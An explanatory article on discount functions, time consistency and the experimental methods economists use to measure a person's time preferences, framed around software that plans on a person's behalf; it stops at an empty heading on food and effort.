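# Measuring a person's time preferences and choosing a discount function for automated decisions

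## Discount functions and time consistency

Time preference is how much less a person values an outcome because it comes later. Economists describe it with a discount function, which gives outcomes less weight as the delay grows. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have tried to measure discount functions in animals and people. Software that plans on a person's behalf needs one too, because a plan trades losses at one date against benefits at another.

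A small change in the weight a program gives to future benefits can change its decisions. Suppose a program decides each month how much of a woman's pay to move into a savings account at 4 percent annual interest. A dollar she saves today becomes $1.04 next year. Assume that an extra dollar does her equal good in either year, and that the program gives benefits a year away a weight of 0.97 relative to benefits today. The saved dollar counts for 1.04 × 0.97, or about $1.01, so the program saves it. With a weight of 0.95, it counts for about $0.99, so the program leaves it for her to spend.

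The programmer could look for the discount function that best predicts what the person would choose for herself, or for the one that ought to guide choices on her behalf. The two can differ. A function that predicts her lapses well may be a poor guide to saving for her, because following it would reproduce those lapses.

### The model and its functions

Most work on the subject starts from the discounted utility model, in which utility means how good an outcome is for the person. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, reduce the model to three assumptions. The weight on an outcome depends only on how far away it is. The utility that a person gets from a given amount of consumption does not change from one period to the next. And the value of a whole plan is the sum of each period's utility multiplied by its weight, so that a plan with consumption x₀ now, x₁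 next period and so on is worth

D(0)·u(x₀) + D(1)·u(x₁) + D(2)·u(x₂) + …

The discount function D(t) is the weight given now to a unit of utility that arrives after a delay t, with D(0) = 1. The discount rate at delay t is the proportional rate at which D is falling. It is −D′(t)/D(t) in continuous time and −ln[D(t + 1)/D(t)] when time is measured in whole periods. When the whole-period rate is small, it is close to the fraction of the weight lost by waiting one more period. If periods are years and D(1) is 0.95, the rate over the first year is about 5 percent.

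A discount rate differs from an interest rate: in the savings example, the bank sets the 4 percent, while the 0.97 or 0.95 describes the woman's preferences. The model doesn't explain why she discounts. Cohen and colleagues mention the chance of dying first, an inability to foresee the future clearly, and a plain preference for having good things sooner. A planner might want to respect some of these reasons and correct for others, but D(t) doesn't distinguish between them.

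The simplest discount function is exponential, D(t) = δ^t, with δ below 1. It reduces value by the same fraction each period. The economist Paul Samuelson put it at the centre of the model in 1937. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that he was trying to find a unique scale for utility. He imagined a person spreading income over time, because her choices would show how much more she values one level of income than another. He needed a discount factor to compare utilities at different dates, and for mathematical convenience he chose one with a constant rate, which planning software now often treats as the neutral default. He stressed that the assumption was arbitrary and rejected the idea that such an exercise could bear on ethical judgments of policy.

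Robert Strotz made a better argument in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He asked whether a person who makes the best plan today will still follow it when she reconsiders it later. He let the weight on an outcome be any function of how far in the future it is, and found that in general she will not follow the plan unless the function is exponential. He also guessed that most people start out with a curve that overvalues the near future, and he drew such a curve but gave no formula for it.

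The hyperbolic formula came from research on animals. Laibson recounts in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) that Shin-Ho Chung and Richard Herrnstein summarised experiments on animal behaviour in the 1960s with a weight of 1/t, and that from 1975 George Ainslie argued that declining discount rates help explain why people have trouble controlling themselves. A weight of 1/t is infinite at zero delay. The standard version now adds 1 to the denominator, giving D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), and psychologists usually credit it to James Mazur's work with pigeons, published in 1987. The parameter k sets the steepness. The discount rate starts at k and falls towards zero so quickly that the weights shrink very slowly at long delays and add up to infinity over an unlimited future, which makes the function harder to compute with. Skalse and Abate avoid this problem in *Partial Identifiability in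 Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2025) by assuming, for most of their results, that the task is certain to end.

In 1992 George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec derived a more flexible curve from axioms, the generalised hyperbola (1 + αt)^(−γ/α). Its discount rate is γ/(1 + αt), so γ is the initial rate and α determines how quickly the rate falls. Setting both α and γ to k gives 1/(1 + kt), and the curve becomes exponential as α approaches zero. This makes it useful when the shape of a person's answers isn't known in advance.

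Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak wrote down the quasi-hyperbolic function in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the generations after it. The generation gives itself a weight of 1 and its successors weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Laibson applied the same weights to a single person over time because they approximate the steep early drop of a hyperbola and keep most of the easy algebra of an exponential. When β is below 1, it measures present bias, the extra weight on immediate outcomes beyond steady discounting. The formula divides time into periods but does not fix their length, so the modeller has to decide whether "the present" is an hour or a month.

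| Function | D(t) | Discount rate at delay t |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | δ^t | −ln δ at every delay |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + kt) | k/(1 + kt) |
| Generalised hyperbolic | (1 + αt)^(−γ/α) | γ/(1 + αt) |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 at t = 0, then βδ^t | −ln(βδ) from now to the next period, −ln δ after that |

Discount functions can give similar weights at some delays and very different weights at others. Cohen and colleagues plot an exponential with δ = 0.944, a generalised hyperbola with α = 4 and γ = 1, and a quasi-hyperbolic function with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.957. For an outcome one period away, the exponential weight is 0.94 and the other two are both about 0.67. Twenty periods away, the three weights are 0.32, 0.33 and 0.29. A program that asked its user only about the distant future could hardly tell which function described that user, even though the exponential gives much more weight to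 the next period than the other two do.

### A preference reversal in numbers

Suppose the woman discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.05 a day and can have $50 today or $80 in 30 days. For simplicity, let each dollar be worth one unit of utility on the day it arrives. (Cohen and colleagues object to treating money this way, since people need not spend a payment when they receive it.) The $80 has a weight of 1/(1 + 0.05 × 30) = 0.4, so it is worth 32 units to her now, and she takes the $50.

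If both payments come 60 days later, the $50 is worth 50/(1 + 3) = 12.5 and the $80, now 90 days away, is worth 80/(1 + 4.5), or about 14.5, so she prefers the $80. The only change is that both payments are delayed by the same amount, and they are still 30 days apart.

If she keeps the same curve as time passes, she will therefore plan to wait for the $80 and later change her mind. The change comes when the $50 is 30 days away, where it is worth 50/2.5 = 20 and the $80, at 60 days, is worth 80/4 = 20. More generally, for a smaller sum S and a larger sum L that arrives g days after it, the two are equal when the smaller one is

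S·g/(L − S) − 1/k

days away. Here that is 50 − 20 = 30 days. With k = 0.1 it would be 40 days, and with k at 0.02 or below she would never strictly prefer the $50 at all. So not every hyperbolic discounter reverses on every pair of options, and the steepness of the curve determines how early the trouble starts. Laibson's own example is a savings plan: this year a person wants to start saving hard next year, and when next year arrives she wants to put off the sacrifice for another year.

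A quasi-hyperbolic discounter reverses her preference at a different moment, when the smaller payment falls in the current period. With 30-day periods, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, she takes an immediate $50 because the $80 is worth only 80 × 0.6 × 0.99, or about $47.50, to her. When the $50 is one or more periods away, β multiplies both payments and cancels. The $80 is then worth 1.6 × 0.99, or about 1.58, times as much as the $50, so she plans to wait for it.

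An exponential discounter never switches preference as both payments move further away. At any distance s, the ratio of the two values is 80δ^(s + 30)/(50δ^s) = 1.6 × δ^30, which does not depend on s. Someone with a daily δ above about 0.984 therefore always prefers the $80, and someone with a lower δ always prefers the $50. For example, an exponential discounter with δ^30 = 0.4 is as impatient today as the woman in the example, and also values the later payment at $32 against $50 for the earlier one. With both payments 60 days further off, she values the $50 at $8.00 and the $80 at about $5.10, so she still prefers the $50.

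### Why consistency singles out the exponential

The exponential discounter's steadiness follows from a general result. A person is time-consistent if she ranks two dated outcomes the same way whenever she makes the comparison, provided that she learns nothing new in between. Suppose that her weights depend on delay alone, so that she applies the same function D afresh each day. Offer her one unit of utility after a delay a, or x units after a longer delay a + b, and choose x so that today she is exactly indifferent:

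D(a) = x·D(a + b)

Let the time a go by. The single unit is now immediate and has a weight of 1, while the x units are b away. If she is time-consistent she is still indifferent, which means that

1 = x·D(b)

Substituting x = 1/D(b) into the earlier equation gives

D(a + b) = D(a)·D(b)

If D never rises as the delay grows, this condition requires that D(t) = δ^t, where δ is D(1). For whole numbers, D(2) = δ², D(3) = δ³, and so on. Since D(½)·D(½) must equal D(1), D(½) is the square root of δ, and the same reasoning covers every other fraction. At any remaining delay, D lies between its values at neighbouring fractions, so it must equal δ^t there too. Strotz reached the same result using calculus. He asked when the consumption plan that is best at the outset stays best at every later date, and found that the logarithm of the discount function has to change at a constant rate. He called this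 the "harmony case".

The other functions fail the test. For the hyperbola with k = 0.05, D(30)·D(30) is 0.16 but D(60) is 0.25. For the quasi-hyperbolic function, D(1)·D(1) is β²δ² but D(2) is βδ², and these are equal only when β = 1. Skalse and Abate also count a fixed planning horizon as a discount function, with a weight of 1 on everything up to n periods away and 0 on everything after. Software with a rolling twelve-month horizon uses such a function, which fails because D(12)·D(1) is 1 but D(13) is 0. The software would reject a costly step that pays off thirteen months from now, but might accept the same step next month.

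Inconsistency can also leave a person worse off than if she had followed either of the plans she was considering. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone with D(t) = 1/(1 + t) who can buy a gym membership (worth −1 to her), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). At the start, she values the whole sequence at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, she values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home, having paid for a membership she doesn't use. She would have been better off going home without buying it and, by her initial valuation, also better off exercising.

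The derivation does not give a value for δ. A person whose δ is 0.5 a day is perfectly time-consistent, but she will make plans that ruin her and carry them out.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

The proof assumes that weights depend only on delay. Strotz distinguished delay from calendar date. He might give extra weight to champagne on 26 September because that day is near, or because it is his birthday. The weight changes as the day approaches only if the reason is its nearness. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point with the example of a person who cares about having wine on day 10 in particular. Her preferences depend on the date, but she and her later self agree about what should happen on that day.

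Questions asked on a single day cannot show whether a person's weights belong to delays or to dates. A second woman could give exactly the same answers today as the hyperbolic discounter but attach her weights to dates: 1 for today, 0.4 for day 30, 0.25 for day 60 and 0.18 for day 90. On day 60 she still uses those weights, so the $80 on day 90 is worth about $58 to her (80 × 0.18/0.25), and she waits for it as planned. On the same day the hyperbolic discounter applies her 30-day weight of 0.4, values the $80 at $32 and takes the $50.

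The same ambiguity applies to declining discount rates in public policy. Craig Webb, an economist at Manchester, contrasts the constant rates used by US public institutions with the declining rates used by various European ones. A declining schedule can lead a government to undo its own plans if officials restart the schedule each year, but not if they keep it tied to the original dates.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, defines three properties that earlier work tended to conflate. Each property requires two answers about the $50 and the $80 to match.

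| Property | Answers that must match |
|---|---|
| Stationarity | What she says today about payments on days 0 and 30, and what she says today about payments on days 60 and 90 |
| Time invariance | What she says today about payments on days 0 and 30, and what she says on day 60 about payments on days 60 and 90 |
| Time consistency | What she says today about payments on days 60 and 90, and what she says on day 60 about those same payments |

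Each property requires a different pair of the three answers to be equal, so if any two properties hold, all three answers are the same and the third property also holds. Halevy's proof combines the definitions in the same way for arbitrary amounts, dates and delays.

The hyperbolic discounter satisfies time invariance but violates stationarity, so she must violate time consistency. The woman whose discount weights are tied to calendar dates violates both stationarity and time invariance, yet she is time consistent. A one-day test would classify a third person as an exponential discounter, because her answers today do not depend on how far away the rewards are. Her preferences are stationary, but she breaks her plan because she has become more impatient by day 60, perhaps after running out of cash.

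Halevy found all of these types of people among 117 first-year students at the University of British Columbia. The students chose between $100 immediately and various sums in a week, and between $100 in four weeks and various sums in five weeks. Four weeks later, they made the second choice again, with the $100 now immediate. Fifteen students had initially answered the two choices differently and then kept to their plans, while 25 had answered both the same way and then changed their answer to the second.

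On the first day, 22 students showed a hyperbolic pattern, meaning they were more impatient about the immediate $100 than about the distant one. Only 3 of them gave the later answer that a fixed hyperbolic curve implies. Eight kept to what they had planned, and the other 11 gave a later answer that matched neither of their earlier ones. These groups are small, and a shift of one dollar in the sum a student demanded counted as a change. But when Halevy disregards shifts of up to a dollar, the groups of 15 and 25 become 14 and 24, so rounding is probably not the main explanation. He suggests that distrust accounts for some of the consistent students. Someone who doubts that the experimenter will pay in the future has a reason to want money immediately, but may be willing to wait another week once the payment has proved to be available.

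If a program fits a hyperbolic discount function to a woman's answers from one afternoon, then locks away her savings because it predicts she will withdraw them early, it assumes time invariance without checking it. The program can check by asking her the same question again when the earlier date arrives.

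## Question formats for eliciting time preferences

Measuring how a person discounts means finding two outcomes at different dates that the person values equally. The outcomes are usually sums of money. Of the 222 publications Cohen and colleagues found in a search for empirical work on discounting, more than 60 percent used choices between earlier and later payments. Money is easy to describe and divide, but turning answers about money into a discount function requires several assumptions. Most of the newer formats are designed to remove one of them.

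### Matching, choice lists and the Monetary Choice Questionnaire

In matching, the person answers a question such as "What amount now is worth as much to you as $100 in a year?" If she says $80, and a dollar adds the same utility at either date, she gives utility a year from now 0.8 times the weight of utility today. Each answer gives an exact point on the discount function, if she can name such an amount. In *On Measuring Time Preferences*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger (2013) asked students what sum today would equal $20 in a month, and one replied "any amount over $20" rather than naming a single amount.

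Matching is also awkward to combine with real money, because paying people the amount they state gives them a reason to overstate it. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak devised a procedure that removes this incentive. In the version that Andreoni and colleagues used, a student wrote down the smallest addition to an early cheque that she would accept in place of $25 in a later one. The experimenters then drew a price at random between $15.00 and $24.99. If the price was at least as high as her figure, she got that amount early, and otherwise she kept the later $25. Inflating her figure could only make her miss prices she would have been glad to accept. The procedure works in principle, but the person has to understand why answering honestly is in her interest.

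In a choice list, which economists call a multiple price list, a person only has to choose between two payments in each row. One of Andreoni and colleagues' lists has six rows, each offering $20 in five weeks or a smaller sum today. The sum today is $19 in the top row and falls to $18, $17, $16, $14 and $11. Going down the list, a consistent person switches at most once, from taking the money today to waiting. The experimenter can pay her what she chose in one row drawn at random, so she has no reason to misstate her preference in any row.

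Suppose she takes $17 today but would rather wait for the $20 than take $16. If dollars measure utility, her weight on a 35-day delay lies between 0.80 and 0.85. With the midpoint of $16.50, her compound yearly rate is

(20/16.50)^(365/35) − 1 ≈ 6.4, or about 640 percent,

and her hyperbolic parameter is

k = (20/16.50 − 1)/35 ≈ 0.006 a day.

The two ends of the interval give yearly rates of 445 and 925 percent, or values of k from 0.0050 to 0.0071. (Experimenters usually quote the compound yearly rate. The continuous discount rate is the logarithm of one plus that figure, here about 200 percent a year.)

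The two conversions of the same answer lead to different decisions. Under the exponential function, $100 in a year is worth about $13 to her today, while under the hyperbolic one it is worth $31. One switching point can set the parameter of either curve, so it provides no evidence about which curve is right.

Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) note in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* that between 10 and 50 percent of people in standard experiments switch more than once within a list, which leaves no single point to convert. Lists also produced more impatient answers than two kinds of matching in a comparison by Freeman and co-workers, cited by Cohen and colleagues. In another comparison, Hardisty and co-workers argued that ready-made options are more likely to influence a person's answers, but found that such answers better predicted behaviour outside the laboratory. This is some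 reason to prefer lists for a program meant to predict its user's choices.

The Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues published in 1999, replaces the list with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Each choice has a break-even value of k. For $50 today or $80 in 30 days, for example, it is (80/50 − 1)/30 = 0.02 a day. Someone takes the $50 if their k is higher than that and waits if it is lower. The scorer orders the questions by break-even value and finds the k that agrees with the most answers, so an occasional mistaken answer has little effect on the estimate.

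This scoring method assumes hyperbolic discounting. An exponential discounter who gives a weight of 0.8 to a 30-day delay gives a weight of 0.8⁶, or 0.26, to a 180-day delay. The first weight implies a k of 0.008 and the second a k of 0.016. The method would report a value in between and treat answers inconsistent with it as mistakes. Because the smaller sum is always available today, the questionnaire also can't distinguish present bias from steady discounting.

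### Delaying both payments

A student who chooses a payment today over a later one may simply be avoiding risk and trouble. If she takes the money today, she may leave with cash in hand, but if she waits, she has to trust the experimenter and perhaps make another trip.

A front-end delay postpones both payments by the same amount, so that neither is immediate. To avoid immediate payments, Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, scheduled every early payment seven days after the experiment. But a front-end delay also hides present bias, because β cancels when both payments are delayed.

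To estimate β, the questioner therefore needs one list that starts today and another that starts later. Suppose the woman is indifferent between $16 today and $20 in five weeks, and between $18 in five weeks and $20 in ten weeks. If dollars measure utility and she discounts quasi-hyperbolically, the first answer gives βδ^35 = 0.8 and the second gives δ^35 = 0.9, with δ measured per day. Dividing the first by the second gives β = 0.89. But if she valued the first $20 at only $16 because she doubted it would arrive, the questioner would mistake her doubt for present bias.

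Andreoni and Sprenger's experiment with the seven-day delay shows that certainty can strongly affect how people choose between earlier and later payments. Eighty students divided money between two dates, and a die rolled immediately afterwards determined whether each payment would be made. In one condition both payments were certain, and in another each had an independent 50 percent chance. Standard theory predicts the same division in both conditions, because only the ratio of the chances matters. But 85 percent of the students departed from this prediction, doing so in more than 80 percent of their opportunities. Students also gave a larger share to the early payment when it was certain and the later one had an 80 percent chance than when both chances were halved. An immediate payment is usually the only certain one on offer, so a preference for certainty can be mistaken for impatience.

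In their convex budget experiment, Andreoni and Sprenger kept payments dated "today" but made them as much trouble to collect as the later ones. All payments went to locked campus mailboxes. Each student received $5 with the early payment and $5 with the later one, so she had two cheques to cash whatever she chose. She addressed both envelopes and wrote the amounts inside them. She also received Andreoni's business card and a promise that he would have any missing payment delivered by hand. Afterwards, 97 percent of the students said they trusted the payments to come. However, even a payment dated today reached its mailbox some hours after the choice, so the experiment could have missed present bias that fades within hours.

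### Hypothetical money, list range and wording

Planning software is unlikely to pay its users for answering questions. Cohen and colleagues see little evidence that the lack of payment matters much. In an experiment by Madden and co-workers, the values of k from real and hypothetical choices correlated at 0.92. Ubfal found no significant effect of real incentives among 449 people in rural Uganda. Many of the other comparisons had 40 participants or fewer and could easily have missed a moderate difference. Real payment can do harm in adaptive formats, where each offer depends on earlier answers, because a shrewd person can feign impatience to get better offers later.

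The range of a list limits what it can measure. In the list that starts at $19 today against $20 in five weeks, the top row corresponds to a compound rate of about 70 percent a year. A person with a yearly rate of 5 percent and a person with a rate of 60 percent would both wait in every row, so the program could not tell them apart.

The gaps between the interest rates in successive rows can also affect the estimate. Gerhardt and Suchy (2024), in *Estimating Preference Parameters from Strictly Concave Budget Restrictions*, consider a person who takes all her money early at zero interest and all of it late at 10 percent, which puts her discount factor between 0.91 and 1. If the lowest positive rate on offer had been 15 percent, the lower limit would have been 0.87. An estimate from inside the interval would probably have changed too, even though her preferences were the same.

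Task order seems to matter less, at least in the one case that Andreoni and colleagues checked. Some of their students answered price lists before a longer budgeting task, others did the reverse, and the results did not differ. The order in which people consider their reasons may matter more, since Weber and co-workers, cited by Cohen and colleagues, found that it affects which payment people choose.

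Wording can also change the answers. Cohen and colleagues report that people choose more patiently when a question gives a calendar date instead of the same delay in days. People are also more patient when each option states the zero payment, as in "$10 today and $0 next week". Andreoni and colleagues' lists include these zeros, so their students may look more patient than they would have on lists without them.

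The direction of the question has a larger effect. People demand more to delay a payment than they will give up to speed it up. Andreoni and colleagues asked what sum today would equal $20 in a month, and what sum in a month would equal $20 today. The average answers were $18.79 and $24.27. If utility is proportional to dollars, the first implies a compound rate of about 110 percent a year and the second about 920 percent. A few very large answers may account for part of the gap, since answers to the second question varied much more. Asking only one question would not reveal that the other might give a very different rate. A program would do better to ask both and treat the difference as part of its uncertainty about the user.

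### How linear utility overstates impatience

All the conversions so far assume linear utility, meaning that the hundredth dollar adds as much utility as the first. If each further dollar adds less, a larger later payment has to include extra dollars to make up for that as well as for the delay. An analyst who ignores this utility curvature attributes all the extra dollars to impatience.

Gerhardt and Suchy give the example of a person whose utility from a payment is its square root. He is indifferent between $100 now and $144 in a year. An analyst who assumes linear utility calculates a weight of 100/144, or 0.69, which is a yearly rate of 44 percent. But the payments are worth 10 and 12 units of utility to him, so his true weight is 10/12, or 0.83, and his yearly rate is 20 percent, less than half the analyst's estimate.

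If utility has the form c^a, with a between 0 and 1, the true weight is the linear-utility weight raised to the power a. Utility is linear when a = 1 and more curved when a is lower. The true continuous discount rate is a times the apparent rate, so a person with a = 0.5 discounts half as fast as she seems to.

This correction assumes that the person consumes only the payment that day. If she would have spent $50 anyway, the analyst must compare √150 − √50 now with √194 − √50 in a year. Her weight is then 0.75 and her yearly rate about 32 percent. With $1,000 of other spending, the rate is 43 percent, almost the same as under linear utility, because the utility curve is nearly straight over such a small addition. So an analyst who knows the curvature must still decide what spending the payment adds to.

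### Adding lottery choices

Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, asked Danish adults to choose between lotteries as well as between dated payments, and used the lottery choices to estimate the curvature of utility. Andreoni and colleagues call this pair of tasks a double multiple price list.

In one of Andreoni and colleagues' lottery lists, the safer lottery pays $10.39 or $8.31 and the riskier one pays $20 or $0.52. The chance of the higher prize is the same in both and rises from 10 percent in the first row to 100 percent in the tenth. A person with linear utility compares average winnings and switches to the riskier lottery at the 50 percent row. A person with square-root utility values the $20 prize less and switches at the 70 percent row. The analyst finds a from the switching row and uses it to convert the dated payments into utility.

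The correction can cut the estimated discount rate by more than half. Andreoni and Sprenger report that Andersen and colleagues estimated an average yearly rate of 25.1 percent under linear utility and 10.1 percent after the correction. Among the students whom Andreoni and colleagues tested, the correction reduced the rate from 102 to 47 percent.

The method assumes that people spend each payment when it arrives, on top of their usual daily spending, which Andersen and colleagues set at 118 kroner, or about $25. It also assumes that the same curvature explains a person's caution about lotteries and her wish to spread money over time. The second assumption is doubtful. Many people turn down small gambles that they should accept under standard theory, since a few dollars hardly change anyone's standard of living. If they do so because they simply dislike uncertainty, the correction removes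 too much of their measured impatience.

### Convex time budgets

Andreoni and Sprenger estimated the curvature of utility from the dated choices themselves. A person who gains less utility from each extra dollar would rather have some money on each date than all of it on one, but a choice list doesn't let her split the payment. Their convex time budget lets her divide 100 tokens between two dates, with tokens for the later date usually worth more.

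Andreoni and Sprenger's *Convex Time Budgets* (2012) describes the task and includes a sample screen with a calendar and five such decisions, each about one payment in a week and another ten weeks later. A later token is always worth 20 cents. When an early token is also worth 20 cents, the screen shows 83 tokens allocated to the early date, for payments of $16.60 early and $3.40 later. When an early token is worth 16 cents, it shows 21 tokens allocated to the early date, for payments of $3.36 early and $15.80 later.

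The experiment took place in January 2009 with 97 first- and second-year students at the University of California, San Diego. Each student made 45 of these decisions. The early payment came after 0, 7 or 35 days, and the later one 35, 70 or 98 days after that. Each of the nine combinations of dates had five budgets. Yearly interest rates ran from zero to about 1,300 percent.

If c₁ is the early payment, c₂ the later one and P the number of later dollars that one early dollar could buy, the budget is

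P·c₁ + c₂ = m,

where m is what she would get by putting every token on the later date. With early tokens at 16 cents and later ones at 20 cents, P is 1.25 and m is $20.

Suppose that her utility from each payment is c^a/a and that the later payment comes g days after the early one. When she has divided the tokens as well as she can, moving a little more money in either direction would bring no gain. The utility of the last early dollar must therefore equal the discounted utility of the P later dollars that it could have bought:

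c₁^(a − 1) = P·βδ^g·c₂^(a − 1)

The factor β appears only if the early payment comes today. Taking logarithms gives

ln(c₁/c₂) = [ln P + g·ln δ + ln β]/(a − 1),

again without ln β if both payments lie in the future. The analyst can now estimate the three parameters from three kinds of variation. How strongly the person responds to the exchange rate P determines a. How she responds to a longer gap then determines δ, and any difference between budgets that start today and budgets that start later determines β.

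The two decisions from the sample screen are enough for a rough calculation. The ratio c₁/c₂ falls from 4.88 to 0.21 as P rises from 1 to 1.25, which gives an a of about 0.93. The division at P = 1 then gives a weight of 0.89 over the 70-day gap, or a yearly discount rate of about 80 percent. The other three decisions do not lie exactly on the curve calculated from these two, so an analyst would fit all five and treat the deviations as error.

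From the budget choices of all 97 students together, Andreoni and Sprenger estimated a yearly discount rate of 30 percent, an a of 0.92 and a β of 1.004. Ordinary price lists gave the same students a median yearly rate of 137 percent, assuming linear utility. The budgets therefore gave a much lower measure of impatience than the price lists, and much less curvature than lotteries usually do.

The β of almost exactly 1 means the students as a group showed no present bias. Andreoni and Sprenger think their payment arrangements are the most likely reason, and the results from their price lists support this view. Only 14 of 84 students (17 percent) looked present-biased on those lists, compared with 30 to 35 percent in earlier studies. The lists did not use tokens, so the budget format is probably not the explanation.

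The estimates are still inferred rather than directly observed, and they depend on what researchers assume about students' other spending. When Andreoni and Sprenger assumed no other spending, one of their methods gave a yearly discount rate of 37 percent and a value of 0.90 for a. When they added the $7.05 a day that students said they spent, the same method gave 25 percent and 0.71.

The experiment also casts doubt on the lottery correction. Curvature estimated from the students' two lottery lists had almost no correlation (0.07) with curvature estimated from their budgets. Budget curvature was correlated with the gap between a student's budget discount factor and her price-list discount factor, as it should be if curvature distorts price lists. But part of that correlation may arise because the budget discount factor and the curvature were estimated from the same token allocations.

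### Predicting new choices

Andreoni and colleagues then tested which method better predicts what people choose. They gave 64 students four price lists, two lottery lists and four sheets of convex budgets, and analysed the answers of 58. Each budget was on paper and offered six divisions instead of 101.

The researchers first used the estimates from each method to predict the answers to the other. Individual estimates from the double price lists correctly predicted 16 percent of the budget choices, compared with 75 percent for estimates fitted to those same choices. The budget estimates correctly predicted 86 percent of the price-list choices, nearly matching the 89 percent for the double-list estimates, which were partly fitted to those choices.

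A fairer test used choices that neither set of estimates was based on. In the task with the random price, students asked for an average of $22.36 early instead of $25 later. Both methods predicted this average to within 12 cents, but only the budget estimates were significantly related to how much each student asked for. In two hypothetical matching questions, the double-list estimates added little to what the budget estimates predicted.

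The advantage is real but small. In the $25 task, the budget estimates had a pseudo-R² of 0.02, where zero means the prediction adds nothing. Both methods also often misjudged the spread of answers. Neither is likely to predict an individual's next choice very accurately. The test compared two methods that both correct for curvature, so it does not show that budgets predict better than a simple choice list that assumes linear utility.

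The budgets did well because most students rarely split their money between dates. They put everything on one date in 88 percent of their decisions, and 35 of the 58 students never split a payment. The double-list estimates implied so much curvature that they predicted splits near the middle.

Glenn Harrison, Morten Lau and Elisabet Rutström objected that these all-or-nothing answers don't fit the model behind the estimates. If a is below 1 and there is no other spending, the first cent on an empty date is worth an unlimited amount, so nobody should leave a date empty. Andreoni and colleagues accept that their equations only approximate such answers, but reply that the answers are evidence against strong curvature and that the budget method predicts better because it registers them. This is a good defence of the method as a predictive tool, but a less convincing one of the exact value of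 a, since a student who never splits a payment gives little information about how sharply her utility curves.

The problem isn't limited to these students. Gerhardt and Suchy list studies in which between 23 and 88 percent of allocations fell at an end of the budget, and in most of the studies that report a figure, it is well above 40 percent. Like a row in a choice list, an allocation at an end gives only a limit on a person's discounting, so she has to make many such choices before the analyst can narrow the range.

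Gerhardt and Suchy propose curved budgets, on which the exchange rate becomes steadily worse as a person moves towards either end. Suppose she can have any two payments whose squares add up to 400. If her utility is linear and she weights the later payment by 0.8, she does best with $15.62 early and $12.49 late, and the ratio of the late payment to the early one is exactly 0.8. On a straight budget she would have put everything on one date. In their online experiment on time preferences, curved budgets reduced the number of all-or-nothing allocations by 87 percent. This is a considerable improvement for a program that needs estimates for one person from a limited number of questions.

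### Measuring discounting without measuring utility

Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Discounting without Measuring Utility*, avoid the need to estimate curvature. Their direct method keeps the amount of each payment fixed and changes how long the payments last. Suppose a person is indifferent between receiving €10 a week in weeks 11 to 20 and receiving €10 a week in weeks 42 to 52. Each payment adds the same utility, v, so

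v·[D(11) + … + D(20)] = v·[D(42) + … + D(52)].

The value v cancels whatever its size, so the ten earlier weeks have the same total weight as the eleven later ones. The analyst learns this without knowing how the person values money.

With more questions of this kind, the analyst can build up the whole discount function. For example, she can ask a person where to divide a year so that weekly payments before the dividing point are worth as much as weekly payments after it. If the person chooses the end of week 24, the first 24 weeks have half the year's total weight. Under exponential discounting, that implies a yearly rate of about 36 percent. The analyst can then have the person divide each part in the same way and check whether the new dividing points fit an exponential function.

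Attema and colleagues report that the method takes less time than earlier ones and gives the same results. It still requires that €10 adds the same utility in every week. If the person expects to be short of money in March and comfortable in October, v differs between the two sides of the equation and no longer cancels. The method also requires that the value of a series of payments equals the sum of the values of the individual payments, and that the person spends each payment roughly when it arrives.

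Cohen and colleagues describe a related approach by Ericson and Noor, who fix both amounts and vary the delays. This approach can test the shape of the discount function without assumptions about utility, but it does not measure how steep the function is.

### Why choices about money may not measure time preference

All these formats treat a payment as if the person consumed it on the day it arrived, but she can save it or borrow against it. Suppose she can have $100 now or $110 in a year, and has savings that earn 4 percent. She should choose the $110 even if she is impatient, because she can spend $100 from her savings today and replace it with the $110 next year. If she instead owes money on a credit card at 20 percent, she should take the $100 even if she is very patient, because using it to pay off part of the debt saves her $120 next year. In both cases her choice reveals an interest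 rate she faces, and her time preference affects only when she spends.

A person who spreads her spending over her whole life would barely change it after receiving the payment. Cohen and colleagues calculate that in a standard model, a 20-year-old who receives $100 would spend about $5 more a year. Coller and Williams suggested that an answer might still reveal a person's discount rate if it fell between the rates at which she can save and borrow. Cubitt and Read showed that even such an answer might not reveal it. For example, a person might prefer consuming $20 tomorrow to consuming $15 today, yet take $15 today because she can spread it over both days.

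Cohen and colleagues also review evidence that people do not treat payments as immediate consumption. Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales offered participants a cheque immediately or a larger one in two weeks. More than half of those who took the immediate cheque waited more than two weeks to cash it. Krupka and Stephens studied 1,194 people in the United States between 1972 and 1974 and found that they became more willing to wait after their finances improved. Carvalho, Meier and Wang found that present bias in poor people's choices about money differed before and after payday, but found no such difference in choices about work. A program that questioned the same person just before and just after payday might therefore fit two different discount functions even though the person's time preferences had not changed.

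The usual reply is that people bracket narrowly, considering an experimental payment separately from the rest of their finances. If so, their answers may still reflect how they feel about waiting. Some evidence supports narrow bracketing. Andersen and colleagues' model fitted best when they assumed that people spent payments on receipt, although they made the same assumption about lottery winnings. When Coller and Williams explained to participants how they could profit by borrowing or saving outside the experiment, the participants became only slightly more patient.

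Many students in the convex budget experiment were not simply comparing its interest rates with those at a bank. The lowest positive rate was about 20 percent a year, so anyone who could borrow more cheaply than that should have put every token on the later date whenever there was interest to earn. The median student's estimated yearly rate was 41 percent, which means that many did not. Some students may still have made the comparison, which would lead them to put everything on one date and to treat budgets that start today like any others. An analyst would read this behaviour as nearly linear utility with no present bias. Andreoni and Sprenger acknowledged in a later comment that this could have influenced their results.

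Neither account seems to fit everyone. Before a program treats a high discount rate as impatience, it should at least check whether the person has high-interest debt and whether she was short of cash on the day she answered.

### Food and effort

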